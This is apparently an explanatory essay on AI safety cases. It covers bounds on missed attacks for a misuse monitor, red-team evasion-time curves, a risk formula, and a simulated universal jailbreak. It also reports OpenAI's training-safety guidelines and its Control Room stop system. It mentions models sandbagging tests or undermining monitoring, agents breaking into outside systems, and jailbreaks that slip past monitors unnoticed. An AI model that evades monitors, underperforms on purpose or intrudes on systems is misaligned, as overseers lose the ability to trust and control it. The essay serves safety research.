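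**0.9 × 2.4 + 0.1 × 1,900 ≈ 190**

Almost all of this comes from the case where the assumption fails. Tripling the number of test attacks would still leave the average at about 190. But if the developer randomly audited 5% of unflagged sessions and found nothing, the 1,900 would drop to about 60 and the average to about 8. Once the test set is reasonably large, labels from real traffic help far more than additional test attacks.

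Safety engineers disagree about how to express this kind of doubt. In their Assurance 2.0 approach, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask whoever writes a safety case to look for "defeaters", which are specific reasons a claim might be false, and to record each one with the evidence that answers it. Some will remain unanswered, and the writers must then explain openly why they accept the remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby allow probabilities in a safety case, but they argue that confidence in it can't be reduced to a single measurement.

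For the hypothetical assistant, "real attackers word their requests more indirectly than our testers" would be a defeater. The developer could address it using harmful events discovered without the monitor, if it had enough of them. Writing "10% doubt" beside the assumption would be less useful, because the developer still wouldn't know what evidence to look for.

Feakins and colleagues list assessing confidence as a defining feature of safety cases in established industries. They also criticise a published AI safety case sketch for placing evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. A catch rate of 96% placed under the claim "the monitor is effective" would have the same gap. The missing argument would need to show why the test attacks represent real events, the point on which the invented assistant's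 ceilings differ by a factor of about 800.

### The dispute over numbers

Some researchers want safety cases to include a numerical estimate of risk. In its sketches of safety cases for more dangerous models, Anthropic treats a bound on the probability of catastrophe as the ideal, though it considers a mathematical guarantee probably infeasible. Such a bound is hard to get in its scenario because the developer can't rule out that the model can deliberately underperform in tests or undermine monitoring. Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

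One objection is that a precise result can hide a weak argument. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They discuss a related criticism by Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. They also oppose turning safety case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should change with the system and its setting.

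Caution can also distort the numbers. Clymer and colleagues note that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. For example, a developer that treated the audit ceiling of 1,900 as a forecast might shut down a service whose monitor misses two events a month.

The example of the invented assistant partly supports both camps. Anyone who saw only "at most 2.4 misses, 95% confidence" would be badly misled about how much the developer knows. But it took a calculation to show that the result depends mainly on one assumption, and that an audit would help more than further test attacks. Publishing the number with its assumptions, and with the upper bound that still holds if the most doubtful assumption is false, seems more useful than publishing the number alone or just saying that monitoring is strong.

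### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

The number of missed sessions doesn't measure how much harm they cause. Clymer and colleagues estimate how much extra time someone who wants to do harm must spend because of safeguards. Their example concerns people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would need weeks or months of help from an AI assistant.

The developer has experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. A red team, people paid to evade the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The result is a curve for each red-team member that relates hours spent evading the safeguards to requests fulfilled.

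If a monitor catches 96% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a user needs 25 attempts on average for every success. But a user who finds a wording that reliably works can keep reusing it. The curve shows this as a sudden rise in fulfilled requests, which a catch rate alone doesn't show.

Red-team members aren't banned during the main test because bans would interrupt them too often. Instead, they are told when they would have lost their accounts, and time is added to their record. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them with a smooth trend line.

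The next step converts time into risk. For a given version of the assistant,

**risk per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t***

where *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. Experts estimate most of these, partly from tests of what the model can do. The red team's results enter through *p*:

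***p*ₛ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₀(*r*/*Q*)**

Here *p*₀ is the success curve without safeguards and *p*ₛ is the curve with them. A user makes *Q* requests a day, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. *E*(*r*) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. Under this formula, safeguards only delay when a user reaches a given chance of success.

Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of success after 300 requests and no chance before that. At 10 requests a day, making those requests takes 30 days without safeguards, or 90 days if evading the safeguards adds 60. Of 100 attempts a year, perhaps 40 last 30 days, but only 5 last 90. Expected successes therefore fall from 2 a year to 0.25. If 0.1 of those would have happened without any AI assistant, the assistant adds 0.15 a year. The developer multiplies this by the damage per success and compares the result with its threshold.

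This calculation assumes, among other things, that the number of attempts each year is fixed, that attempts are independent, and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but say that developers can make all of them conservative.

They argue that the red team is relevant much as a developer would argue that its test attacks are harder than real ones. Red-team members should be more competent on average than novice attackers and have at least the same resources, including jailbreaks bought on black markets. The developer pays them large sums for successful attacks and gives them no shares in the company. It also avoids training the safeguards on their requests, except through the routine patching that would happen in use. Expert assessment is the only evidence listed for several other premises, such as the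 premise that the set of requests is representative.

### Three months to respond

Safeguards that work when a model is released can fail later, so Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case. In each run, novices begin their attempts at random times. At a chosen time, someone releases a universal jailbreak, a procedure that changes any question so that the model answers it as if it had no safeguards. The researchers use many runs to estimate how the annual risk changes after the jailbreak's release.

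In the numerical example above, evasion time would fall to zero and expected successes would eventually return to 2 a year, eight times the earlier figure. The rise would take time because people still need weeks of work to succeed. With Clymer and colleagues' example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. They conclude that a developer that corrects the problem within one month has enough time, since it can restrict access to the assistant if no repair works.

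The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month limit starts when the developer notices the growing risk. The plan therefore works only if the developer notices in less than two months. This is why Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working throughout deployment and to search the internet for new methods. A developer that relied on the number of attacks its monitor caught and confirmed could easily notice too late, because a jailbreak that evades the monitor doesn't raise that number.

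The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt to cause harm. A widely shared jailbreak might well prompt more attempts, which would shorten the three months. The simulation further assumes that, for people already partway through an attempt, the chance of success grows from then on at a rate that depends only on how far they have got and which assistant they are using.

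The result applies only to slow threats. If a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a one-month grace period would be far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. A safety bound for an agent that can delete data or break into a system within minutes can't rely on a grace period like this.

### What OpenAI asked for in September 2026

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after its agents had broken into outside systems. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI was still writing a framework for this, and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings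 new complexity.

OpenAI's guidelines for AI training safety cover three technical areas: training that discourages misbehaviour, containment, and live monitoring. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that the monitoring must have high recall for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

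Several of the procedures deal with doubt about assumptions. Another team member must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, which Bloomfield and Rushby call defeaters, and assesses the risk independently. The training team must respond to this report. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid.

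The guidelines also contain an expiry condition. OpenAI must start a plan to pause all affected training runs if a new finding, such as a security hole, might invalidate the safety case, even if nobody has proved the case wrong.

Neither 卜 nor The Indian Express reports a minimum catch rate, a confidence level or a limit on missed events for the monitor. "High recall" could therefore mean 80% or 99.9%, and it applies only to known kinds of misbehaviour. The Indian Express mentions "blocking thresholds" for how often models recognise that they are being tested, but gives no values. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't apply to a deployed service such as the invented assistant.

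Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. By November, OpenAI also had a central system, Control Room, that stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

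Together these targets allow about an hour between detecting a concern and stopping the model. They reduce the harm from events that the monitor catches, but they don't limit how many it misses. Control Room also requires an approved safety justification for every task in which a model acts as an agent. If the system itself fails, it blocks all requests from frontier research models until it is working again. A developer could similarly stop the service when a safety bound expires, unless someone renews the claim.

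On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how capable models may become before safeguards catch up. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested setting common benchmarks using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity can help show how capable a model is, but it doesn't measure how often a monitor catches the model misbehaving. A numerical standard for "reliably" would have to come from the other evaluations, and Anews doesn't report one.
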